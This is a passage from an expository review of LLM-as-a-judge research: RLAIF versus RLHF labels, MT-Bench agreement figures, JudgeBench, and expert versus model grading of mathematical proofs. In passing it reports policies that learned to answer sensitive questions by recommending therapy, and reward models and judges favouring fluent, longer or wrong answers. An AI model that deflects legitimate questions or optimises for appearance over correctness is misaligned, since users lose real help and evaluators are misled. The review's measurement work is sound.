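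Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. He measured Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The correction divides by this number. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison that used a shared calibration for both models, the corrected estimate ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. On mathematics questions, J differed much less between the models, and the estimates were more reliable. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before sharing a calibration, which means paying for human labels on every system and losing part of the saving.

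## Summaries and dialogue: training on human labels and on AI labels

Developers collect preference labels mostly to train models, so labels can also be judged by the models trained on them. In 2023, Google researchers trained one copy of a model on human labels and another on AI labels, then asked people which copy wrote better summaries and chat replies. The researchers used comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had already collected from human raters. Agreement among those raters is the natural baseline for the AI labels.

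### How often the early raters agreed

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. They trained these raters, discussed hard cases with them and dismissed the weakest. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 40 contractors for a much wider range of requests. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic were less strict with their crowdworkers, who chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn or, for a separate dataset, the more harmful one. The team spot-checked the workers' writing but did not filter them on agreement, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful"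 meant. The HH-RLHF dataset comes from this work. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared asking crowdworkers for one overall preference with asking about helpfulness and safety separately.

| Study | Who is compared | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters, training data | 72% |
| | Rater and researcher, one subset | 77% |
| | Two researchers, same subset | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two raters who supplied training labels | 73% |
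| | Two raters who did not | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworker and researcher | 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69% |
| | Two crowdworkers, safety only | 67% |
| | Two crowdworkers, one overall preference | 62% |

For balanced two-way labels, these figures correspond to kappas between about 0.2 and 0.55. They are dated, since the raters compared outputs of much weaker models than those of 2026. Better outputs may well be harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model became less accurate when both replies in a pair had high scores.

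Some of the disagreement probably came from people overlooking things. The researchers in the summary study agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater were right 72% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 81% of the time. The actual gain was smaller, so either the raters shared some of their mistakes or the researchers' own verdicts were sometimes wrong.

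The largest reward model trained on the Anthropic labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, presumably because random mistakes cancel out over many examples. But averaging does not remove mistakes that many crowdworkers share. The team did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with links that did not work. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The model strongly preferred a fluent explanation, which gave the wrong number of electors needed to win (250), to a reply in which the assistant admitted not knowing.

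Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students relabel 720 of the Anthropic pairs, with two students per pair. The students could also state no preference, and they agreed on 59% of pairs. Most of the gap between this figure and OpenAI's much higher ones comes from the no-preference option. The published shares imply that both students picked a winner on about 69% of the pairs and picked the same one on about 50%, which is 72% agreement when both stated a preference.

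The students were not very consistent with themselves either. Each also graded the replies one at a time, and the preferences implied by those grades matched their direct choices on only 60% of pairs, again counting "no preference" as a label. Language models agreed with one another more than the students did, but their preferences correlated only moderately with the students'.

### How PaLM 2 labelled the same pairs

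Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, as the judge. For summaries, they defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in the prompt and asked the model to explain which of two summaries was better. They then included this explanation in a second prompt that ended just before the verdict, where the next word should be "1" or "2". They recorded the probability the model gave to each digit and rescaled the two to add up to 1. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

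If the model gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the soft label for A is the average, 0.75, and the reward model learns to score A about 1.1 points above B. If the model instead gives whichever summary comes first a probability of 0.8, A gets 0.8 in one run and 0.2 in the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward model learns that the summaries are equally good. One may be better, but a label of 0.5 does less damage than a confident label for the worse summary.

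The procedure for helpful dialogue was similar, with a shorter prompt. For harmlessness, the best prompt contained two worked examples and no written reasoning. The researchers estimated that, at 2023 prices, one AI label for summaries cost $0.06 and one human label cost $0.67.

For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the original human labels and one on the AI labels. They then used each reward model to train a policy, starting from the same small version of PaLM 2, which also served as the baseline. Three people ranked each set of answers by quality, without ties. For harmlessness, they judged each reply separately, because many replies were equally safe.

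### What the two kinds of label produced

People preferred both trained policies to the baseline by similar margins. The "equal length" columns show the researchers' estimates of the win rates if the answers had been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
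| Human labels beat baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

In the uncorrected figures, no difference between AI and human labels was statistically significant. Both trained policies wrote summaries averaging about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline, and this extra length accounted for more than half of the apparent gain on summaries. It inflated the gains from both kinds of label about equally, so it weakens the case for the training more than the case for AI labels.

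The AI labels did better on harmlessness. Raters judged 88% of replies harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline. The human labels may have been unusually poor here. Bai and colleagues mention that some crowdworkers made errors in early versions of their task because they found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while picking the least harmful one. The harmless rate also doesn't measure usefulness. A policy that answered every sensitive question by recommending therapy would score well, and the same team had seen policies learn to do this.

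Agreement with human labels would have predicted a different outcome. Reward models trained on human labels matched held-out human preferences more often than those trained on AI labels, with accuracies of 79.3% against 74.2% on summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% on helpfulness and 72.1% against 69.7% on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues point out that this test favors a reward model trained on human labels, because the test labels come from the same source. Such a model can gain accuracy by learning those raters' habits, which does not necessarily make other people like its policy more.

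They also compared two prompts for labelling summaries. The more detailed prompt, with written reasoning, produced labels that matched human ones slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%). The reward model trained on those labels was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%), yet people preferred summaries from the policy trained with it 59% of the time. This is another case where the less accurate reward model led to the preferred policy, though the comparison covers only two policies.

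Even a poor judge's labels were useful for training. The smallest PaLM 2 matched confident human labels on summaries only 62.7% of the time, and it picked the same position on 56% of pairs when the order of the two summaries was swapped. People still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the large judge's labels, and the difference was not significant. Averaging over both orders probably helped, because it turns many of the verdicts caused by order into weak labels.

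The researchers then dropped preference labels. They had the smallest PaLM 2 grade each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and used the probability-weighted average of the ten grades as the reward. Direct grading avoids the need for a reward model, which is trained on the early policy's answers and often becomes less reliable as the policy changes. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and the resulting helpful dialogue responses 66% of the time. In the dialogue experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

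*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) relays a critique by Sharma and colleagues, who argue that gains from AI labels may come from using a stronger model as the judge. In the main experiment, PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the policy it helped to train, so this may explain part of the 71%. It can't explain the gains from a judge the same size as the policy.

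### Limits of the experiment

Raters could check these texts quickly. One Reddit post in the paper describes a computer that cost 5,000 kronor and a monitor that cost about 2,000. The policy trained on AI labels summarized this as a computer for 7,000 kronor. Anyone can catch this mistake by glancing back at the post, whereas a mistake in a long report is harder to catch.

Lee and colleagues' comparison for summaries is also too favorable to their judge. They compare its 78% agreement with the 73–77% reported for people in the original study and conclude that it performs well. But they measured the 78% only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, while the human figures include doubtful pairs. Stiennon and colleagues set their own threshold for high confidence so that such labels would agree with researchers about 80% of the time. On comparable pairs, the judge was therefore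 probably about as good as a human rater or slightly worse. For dialogue, without this filter, the best prompts reached 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. Both figures are close to the students' 72% without ties and above the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers.

A more basic limit is that human preference was the final standard, so the comparison could not reveal a flaw that both policies shared and the evaluators overlooked. Even the policy trained on human labels depended partly on AI judgment, because a language model helped choose which version of each policy went to the evaluators.

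### When people prefer the answers but are less satisfied

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, found a case where preference and quality moved in opposite directions. The Tencent team used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a modest model even then, to label answers to Chinese and English prompts, and then checked samples by hand. Excluding ties, the AI labels matched the manual ones on 78% of pairs in open question answering, 57% in a group that included reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries, 56% in mathematics, and 48% in multiple-choice questions, which is about chance. Even when shown the question, the judge tended to favor detail and style over the right answer.

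The team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on these labels and had people evaluate it on 240 prompts. They compared its answers with those it gave before the training, and also marked whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful. The trained model won 58% of the comparisons, but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%, and it fell further when training continued.

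According to Li and colleagues, the wins came mainly from better presentation of already acceptable answers. For example, when asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, the model gave the right answer both before and after training, but afterwards it also showed the working and won the comparison. In other cases, the extra detail introduced mistakes. The drop in satisfaction amounts to only 11 prompts and could be chance, but benchmark scores also suggest a real decline. The average over four tests of knowledge, mathematics and code fell from 47 to 39 midway through training.

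To fix this, they gave the judge the correct answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The judge first checked each final answer against the known solution, and every correct answer then ranked above every wrong one. The judge compared reasoning only among correct answers, and pairs of wrong answers were not used in training. Label accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice. The new model won 57% of comparisons and gave satisfactory answers to 65% of prompts, and its benchmark average held steady at the same point in training.

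The study shows that a win rate like those in Lee and colleagues' experiment can rise while answers get worse, at least on tasks where a wrong answer can look good. It does not show that people would have labelled these pairs better, because it had no version trained on human labels.

### Combining human and AI labels

Simply combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone when Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not significant. A mixture might still be better than either if human and AI labels have different weaknesses. Lee and colleagues suggest other designs, such as starting with AI labels and then collecting human ones on the improved policy's answers, or using far more AI labels than human ones.

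People and models can also split the labeling by subject. The first RLAIF system took its harmlessness labels from a model and its helpfulness labels from people, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025).

*RLTHF* (2025) instead divides the work by difficulty. A general-purpose model labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The rewards it assigns to its own training pairs help separate labels that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. People correct the doubtful labels, and the cycle repeats. The method reached accuracy comparable to full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work.

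The saving depends on being able to spot the judge's mistakes. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, the reward model can learn that rule too, and the wrong labels will look consistent with the rest. The 2025 review that relays Sharma and colleagues' critique describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as biased but low in noise. If that is right, a developer should also have people label a random sample of the pairs that look easy. Liu and colleagues mention 2026 work that combines many biased AI labels with a few human ones, much like the pass-rate corrections in the previous section.

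People can also guide the AI judge instead of replacing some of its labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the AI judges were given the human raters' guidelines, up to eight labelled examples, and notes on what a good answer to the prompt needed. Those guidelines also covered using language models and web search, so "human label" may no longer mean a label made without AI.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) goes further by collecting several people's judgments for every training prompt. The annotators compare two reference answers, mark whether each one leaks private information or leaves out something the task needs, and explain why. The judge uses these notes to score new answers to the same prompt. In a second version, a reward model trained on the notes scores answers without them, so it can also handle prompts that nobody has annotated.

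The order of training pairs also affects how often a reward model agrees with human labels. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) trains on easy AI-labelled pairs first, then hard ones. Its reward models matched human labels more often than those from conventional RLAIF, especially on difficult pairs.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested how few human labels might be enough. It trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on a limited number of labels and used it to label the rest of the data. It then compared a policy trained on the probe's labels with one trained on 50,000 original labels from HH-RLHF, about 100 times as many as the probe was trained on. In a small human evaluation, the policy trained on the probe's labels won 76% of comparisons when both policies were trained with IPO. With direct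 preference optimization, which is more sensitive to wrong labels, it lost.

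## Open-ended chat answers: the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena comparison

The often-repeated claim that model judges agree with people about 80% of the time comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The study compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on chatbot answers with thousands of human votes. It reported agreement of over 80%, about the same as between two people. The figure is correct, but it excludes every comparison that either side called a tie, more than a third of the data.

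### How the study worked

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1 and three small open models (Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA).

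The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from two unnamed models and vote after each turn, which produced about 3,000 votes. The study calls these raters experts only because they were more skilled than typical crowdworkers; they did not specialize in the subjects of the questions. They earned $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $35 an hour, which implies they spent less than two minutes on each question and its four answers.

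Chatbot Arena collected about 30,000 user votes in its first month, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of them. Only one person votes on each conversation, so these data don't measure agreement between humans.

GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers in both orders, picking a winner or a tie each time. The researchers counted conflicting verdicts as ties.

### The figures with ties

| Who is compared | With ties | Without ties |
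|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a rater, first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two raters, first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a rater, second turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two raters, second turn | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena user | 64% | 87% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The figures usually quoted, 85% agreement for GPT-4 against 81% for a second person, come from the right-hand column, which excludes ties. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with a human judge is three percentage points higher than a second person's on the first turn and one point lower on the second.

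The published counts also make it possible to work out roughly how the first-turn comparisons ended:

| Outcome | GPT-4 and a rater | Two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 54% |
| Both say tie | 12% | 9% |
| Only one says tie | 24% | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 10% | 13% |

The two columns are very similar, so GPT-4 behaved much like another rater on these questions. Its four-point lead without ties is weaker evidence, because chance could produce a gap that large in samples of this size and dropping ties can inflate an inconsistent judge's agreement rate. Claude v1, which strongly favored whichever answer came first, agreed with raters on 54% of first-turn comparisons when ties were included. Excluding ties raised its agreement to 85%, the same as GPT-4's, but left fewer than half of its comparisons.

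### Why agreement depends on the pairs

The six models differed widely in quality. LLaMA, which was not trained as an assistant, won 2% of its coding comparisons, while GPT-4 won 56%. Zheng and colleagues also calculated agreement separately for each pair of models, again without ties. Agreement rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

This is to be expected. In one example, a user asks for three ways in which bond purchases by the US central bank affect daily life. LLaMA mentions an increase in the money supply three times, while Vicuna discusses interest rates, inflation and jobs. Picking the better answer takes little skill. When both answers are competent, the choice may depend on how much detail a rater likes, or on a small error that one rater notices and another misses. GPT-4's verdicts were also less stable when the pair was close.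 Reversing the order of the answers left 99% of its verdicts unchanged for GPT-3.5 against LLaMA, but only 68% for GPT-3.5 against Claude.

The overall figure therefore depends on how many of the pairs are close. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 70% of close pairs and on all unequal ones. Overall agreement is then 85% if half of the pairs are close, 76% if four in five are, and 94% if only one in five is. A developer who compares two versions of the same model will have mostly close pairs and should expect a figure nearer 70%, even without ties.

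### When raters saw GPT-4's reasons

When a rater's MT-Bench vote differed from GPT-4's, the website showed the rater GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases, including 34% in which they were willing to change their vote and 41% in which they kept it.

Perhaps GPT-4's judgments reflected details that the raters had overlooked. In the study's example, a user asks for four catchy headlines about bio-energy that also address its ethical dilemmas. One set never mentions ethics, an omission that GPT-4's explanation identifies and a rater can confirm by rereading the headlines. People who spend two minutes on four answers will sometimes miss such things. The researchers also cast some votes themselves. Across both turns, excluding ties, they agreed with GPT-4 about 90% of the time and with the raters about 85%. But they had written GPT-4's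 instructions, so their criteria may have been closer to GPT-4's than the raters' were.

The raters may also have changed their votes because the argument was fluent. They saw an argument for only one side, and raters who had agreed with GPT-4 saw no argument against its choice. To measure persuasion, the researchers could have shown some raters an equally well-written argument for a randomly chosen answer and counted how many changed their votes. Without that control group, the 34% could include both corrected mistakes and abandoned good votes. The 41% who kept their choice suggest that many of the disagreements were matters of taste rather than mistakes by either side.

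Developers who show raters an AI critique before they vote will probably raise agreement between the raters and the model, but the labels will become more accurate only if the critiques are mostly right.

### Wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted

GPT-4's explanations could be fluent but wrong, as its judgments of mathematics answers show. The researchers had it compare LLaMA's and Vicuna's answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts. They counted a verdict as a failure if GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct.

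| Instructions to GPT-4 | Failures |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, then judge | 6 of 20 |
| Judge with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 could solve some of these problems. One was to find the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. The chatbots answered $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and marked that answer correct. When the researchers asked it the question separately, it answered $280.

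Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem first helped, but it could still see the chatbots' answers while it worked. Another problem was to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10, of which there are 19. One chatbot gave this answer without working, and the other showed its working but miscounted and got 20. GPT-4 copied the working, including the miscount, and chose the wrong answer, although it had again found the right one on its own.

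Reference-guided judging prevents this kind of copying. GPT-4 first solves the problem in a separate conversation, and the researchers then add its solution to the judging prompt. The "reference answer" in the table is GPT-4's own work, not an official solution. If GPT-4 cannot solve the problem, the reference will be wrong too, and the judge may reject a correct answer. Both this method and solving first in the same prompt clearly improved on the default, but ten questions are too few to say how much better this method is than the other.

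Mathematics makes up only an eighth of MT-Bench, so a judge can do badly on it and still have high overall agreement. The human raters could also see a reference solution for some of the mathematics and reasoning questions.

### Does the result hold for other human labels?

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested model judges on a much wider range of tasks. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 existing datasets with human labels and contains over 70,000 items. Eleven models labeled the items, usually with the same instructions the human raters had received. The labels are categories and grades rather than choices between two answers.

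GPT-4o, the best judge overall, had an average kappa of 0.28 on the categories and an average rank correlation of 0.50 on the grades. But its results varied widely between datasets:

| What the raters judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Single human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Computer-generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translations (WMT 2020) | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
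| Dialogue replies (Persona Chat) | Correlation | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Dialogue replies (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The last column compares single raters with the combined verdict of all raters. That verdict is easier to match than one other person's, so the raters' agreement with it sets a demanding standard for the judge. GPT-4o still met or nearly met that standard on summaries and recipes.

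Its poor results on dialogue replies are surprising given the MT-Bench results. One reason may be that raters rated separate qualities, such as how engaging a reply was, while the MT-Bench raters chose an overall winner between models that often differed greatly. The judges also had to answer without explaining themselves, though asking for written reasoning did not reliably help.

Bavaresco and colleagues replaced models' refusals and invalid labels with random labels. These replacements were often needed on questions about safety and toxicity, and they lower agreement. But random labels pull kappa towards zero, so they cannot explain a value of −0.24.

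On graded tasks, all the models agreed more with non-expert raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative. The models also agreed more with people when judging human-written text than when judging machine-written text, which is what developers mostly need judges for. Both comparisons are across different datasets, so other differences between the tasks may explain the results. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

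### Pairs with a known correct answer

JudgeBench, a separate benchmark with a confusingly similar name, tests judges' accuracy instead of their agreement with people. To build it, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers several times each. They kept the questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge cannot rely on differences in style between models. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

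A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Prompted to write its own answer first, GPT-4o scored 57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 81%. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's result as only slightly better than random guessing. That is true if the guessing judge picks the same answer in both orders and so scores 50%, but a judge that guessed afresh each time would score only 25%.

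As judges, the models picked the correct answer about as often as they solved the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65%. This varied by subject. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it (75% against 59%), while Claude solved 88% of the coding questions but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly. Models also had difficulty detecting their own mistakes. When Claude judged a second set of pairs, which it had written itself, its score fell to 45%.

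Judges have improved greatly since then, but this hardly shows on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues ran both benchmarks in March and April 2026:

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench, without ties | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 85% | 96% |
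| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 85% | 96% |

Norman and colleagues score JudgeBench more leniently than the original study did, which helps explain why GPT-4o does better here. Based on the kappas, the percentages appear to leave out pairs the judge called a tie. If those counted as errors, Claude Opus 4.6 would score about 94% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 92%. Both changed their verdict on only 2% of pairs when the order of the answers was switched, so the original scoring would probably lower their results slightly. Norman and colleagues also turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered some models' scores.

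On MT-Bench, all six judges are within two points of one another and close to the 85% that GPT-4 reached in 2023. They have little room to improve because the human raters disagree among themselves. In the original data, even the majority vote matched individual raters only about 90% of the time when ties were excluded. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same agreement on MT-Bench, although Llama makes about nine times as many errors on JudgeBench. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on six benchmarks and also found that results on one benchmark often did not carry over to another.

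The highest JudgeBench scores may be close to the limit set by errors in the answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the official answer. They flagged 14% of the knowledge pairs they analyzed and 3–7% in the other categories, about 9% overall. Across all the benchmarks they studied, GPT-5.4 judged about four in five flagged items to have a wrong or debatable label. If the same holds for JudgeBench, a perfect judge would score in the low to mid-90s, and differences between the top judges would mean little.

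Even judges that do very well on JudgeBench can be poor at predicting human votes. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports two scores per benchmark for each judge. Based on the higher score, four recent open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and Gemma 4 31B, reached 88–94% on JudgeBench, though these scores apparently cover only the knowledge questions. The same models reached only 62–66% on Arena-Expert, a set of Arena users' votes on expert-level prompts. Today's chatbots are often close in quality, so some of these votes probably reflected taste, while others may reflect an error that the user or the judge missed.

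## Mathematical proofs graded by experts and by models

Personal taste matters much less in grading a mathematical proof than in comparing chat answers. Either the steps establish the conclusion or they don't, and one false step can void everything that depends on it. A well-known trick proof starts from two equal, nonzero numbers, a = b:

1. a² = ab
2. a² − b² = ab − b²
3. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
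4. a + b = b
5. 2b = b, so 2 = 1

Only step 4 is wrong, because it divides both sides by a − b, which is zero. A rater who gave credit line by line would give four points out of five to a proof of a false statement.

Errors in proofs by language models are usually harder to find, and failed solutions seldom include a statement that the model could not solve the problem. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,700 failed solutions and found such a statement in only 114. A model can also reach the correct final answer with an invalid proof. On problems with a numerical answer, OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% of its accuracy when the proof also had to be valid, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8%.

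### How often experts agree about a proof

The corpus contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 competition problems, most of them at high-school level. Six models from 2025 wrote the proofs, and 13 people graded them over four weeks. All the graders had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, gave a written reason, and could abstain or flag a verdict as uncertain. Written guidelines limited how many small omissions a correct proof could contain. Four graders tested the guidelines on about 300 proofs, and the team then rewrote the unclear parts.

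Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Since 43% of all the proofs were correct, this agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80, far above the 0.2 to 0.55 for early preference labels on summaries and dialogue. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and clearer instructions could not have prevented them.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each grader was wrong about 5% of the time, assuming the graders' errors were independent. If subtle flaws also led both graders to the same wrong verdict on 5% of proofs, each would be wrong almost 10% of the time, but they would still agree on 90.4% of proofs.

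Experts do not always agree this well. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) report kappas from 0.48 to 0.83 between pairs of human graders on graduate-level graph theory, though with only 11 proof problems. The human graders and the model judge disagreed particularly over long-winded and nearly complete proofs.

### Did AI summaries influence the graders?

After several hundred proofs, the corpus team began using o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to summarize each proof for the graders. The summaries included possible gaps in the proof but no verdict. Graders reported that the summaries helped them find errors faster and more accurately.

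The summaries could also have biased the graders towards the model's opinion. Dekoninck and colleagues checked this by comparing how often graders agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is better evidence than most labelling projects offer, but the team did not assign summaries at random, and the mix of problems changed during the project. A small shift could have gone unnoticed. The result also doesn't confirm the graders' impression, since graders who caught more real errors should have agreed more often with any judge that is usually right. The team left the summaries out of experiments in which o4-mini selected the proofs.

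### Models as graders of the same proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues then had models grade 292 of the proofs, of which 36% were correct. All the judges date from 2025.

| Judge | One verdict | Majority of five verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |
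| Failing every proof | 64% | 64% |

GPT-5 agreed with the human graders about as often as they agreed with each other. If everyone's errors were independent, a single GPT-5 verdict would be right about 94% of the time and a single human verdict about 95%. With 292 proofs, the margin of error on GPT-5's agreement is about 3.5 points, which is too large to tell whether GPT-5 or a human grader is more accurate. GPT-4.1, at the bottom of the table, did worse than a judge that failed every proof without reading it.

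Giving the judges an official solution hardly changed their accuracy. Training an open model with 8 billion parameters on the experts' labels raised its accuracy from 71% to 84%, although the test proofs came from the same collection as the training proofs.

Three of the four models that graded their own proofs were less accurate on those than on other models' proofs. For example, o3 graded 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85–88% of the others. A developer who lets a model check its own work can expect more grading mistakes than the table suggests.

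Comparing proofs may work better than grading them one at a time. o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of a set of hard competition problems, then tried to pick the best. A random pick was correct 26% of the time. Picking by pass/fail verdicts or by marks from 0 to 7 raised this to about 36%, and picking by pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%. This may be partly because a lenient judge passes several of the eight proofs and then has no basis for choosing among them. A simple knockout tournament did almost as well as a fuller one, so the gain did not come mainly from extra computation. On a larger set of 134 problems, the fuller tournament beat a random pick by 17 percentage points.

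### University proofs and lenient judges

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap between experts and model judges in university mathematics. Its 272 problems, in ten fields, were reworded from textbooks and qualifying exams, and five models from 2025 wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral-level training, spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Where possible, two experts worked on each problem and a third settled disagreements. The possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, which allowed for flaws in the writing but not in the logic.

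Seven model judges then graded the same proofs, of which the experts had passed 67.7%. The table shows the two judges whose pass rates were closest to the experts' and the most lenient judge. The kappas and the last two figures for wrongly failed proofs are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Released | Pass rate | Share of bad proofs passed | Share of good proofs failed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
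| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 0.28 |

"Bad" and "good" here refer to the experts' verdicts. DeepSeek-V3 passed about 40% of the proofs the experts had failed. Its overall pass rate was still the closest to theirs, but only because it also failed many proofs they had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro had a higher pass rate but agreed with the experts more often. Even so, the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed.

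Mean scores also show leniency. In the field where each was most lenient, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) averaged 0.18 above the experts, DeepSeek-V3 0.20, Qwen 2.5 Max (January 2025) 0.30 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.36. Leniency varied so much between fields that DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 (July 2025) averaged 0.14 and 0.15 below the experts in complex analysis. GPT-5.2 Pro's mean scores were closest to the experts' in most fields.

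The judges used two rubrics. The expert rubric accepted steps that a specialist would find trivial, while the course rubric penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the judge largely ignored the stricter instructions and that better rubrics will bring little improvement. The figures support the first conclusion more than the second. The experts had graded only with the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course rubric should have agreed with them less.

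The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts on about 82% of the university proofs, while the older GPT-5 agreed on 89% of proofs for the competition problems. The two studies share no proofs, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. One likely factor is that many of the university proofs were sound in outline but had one serious gap.

### A planted error, worked through

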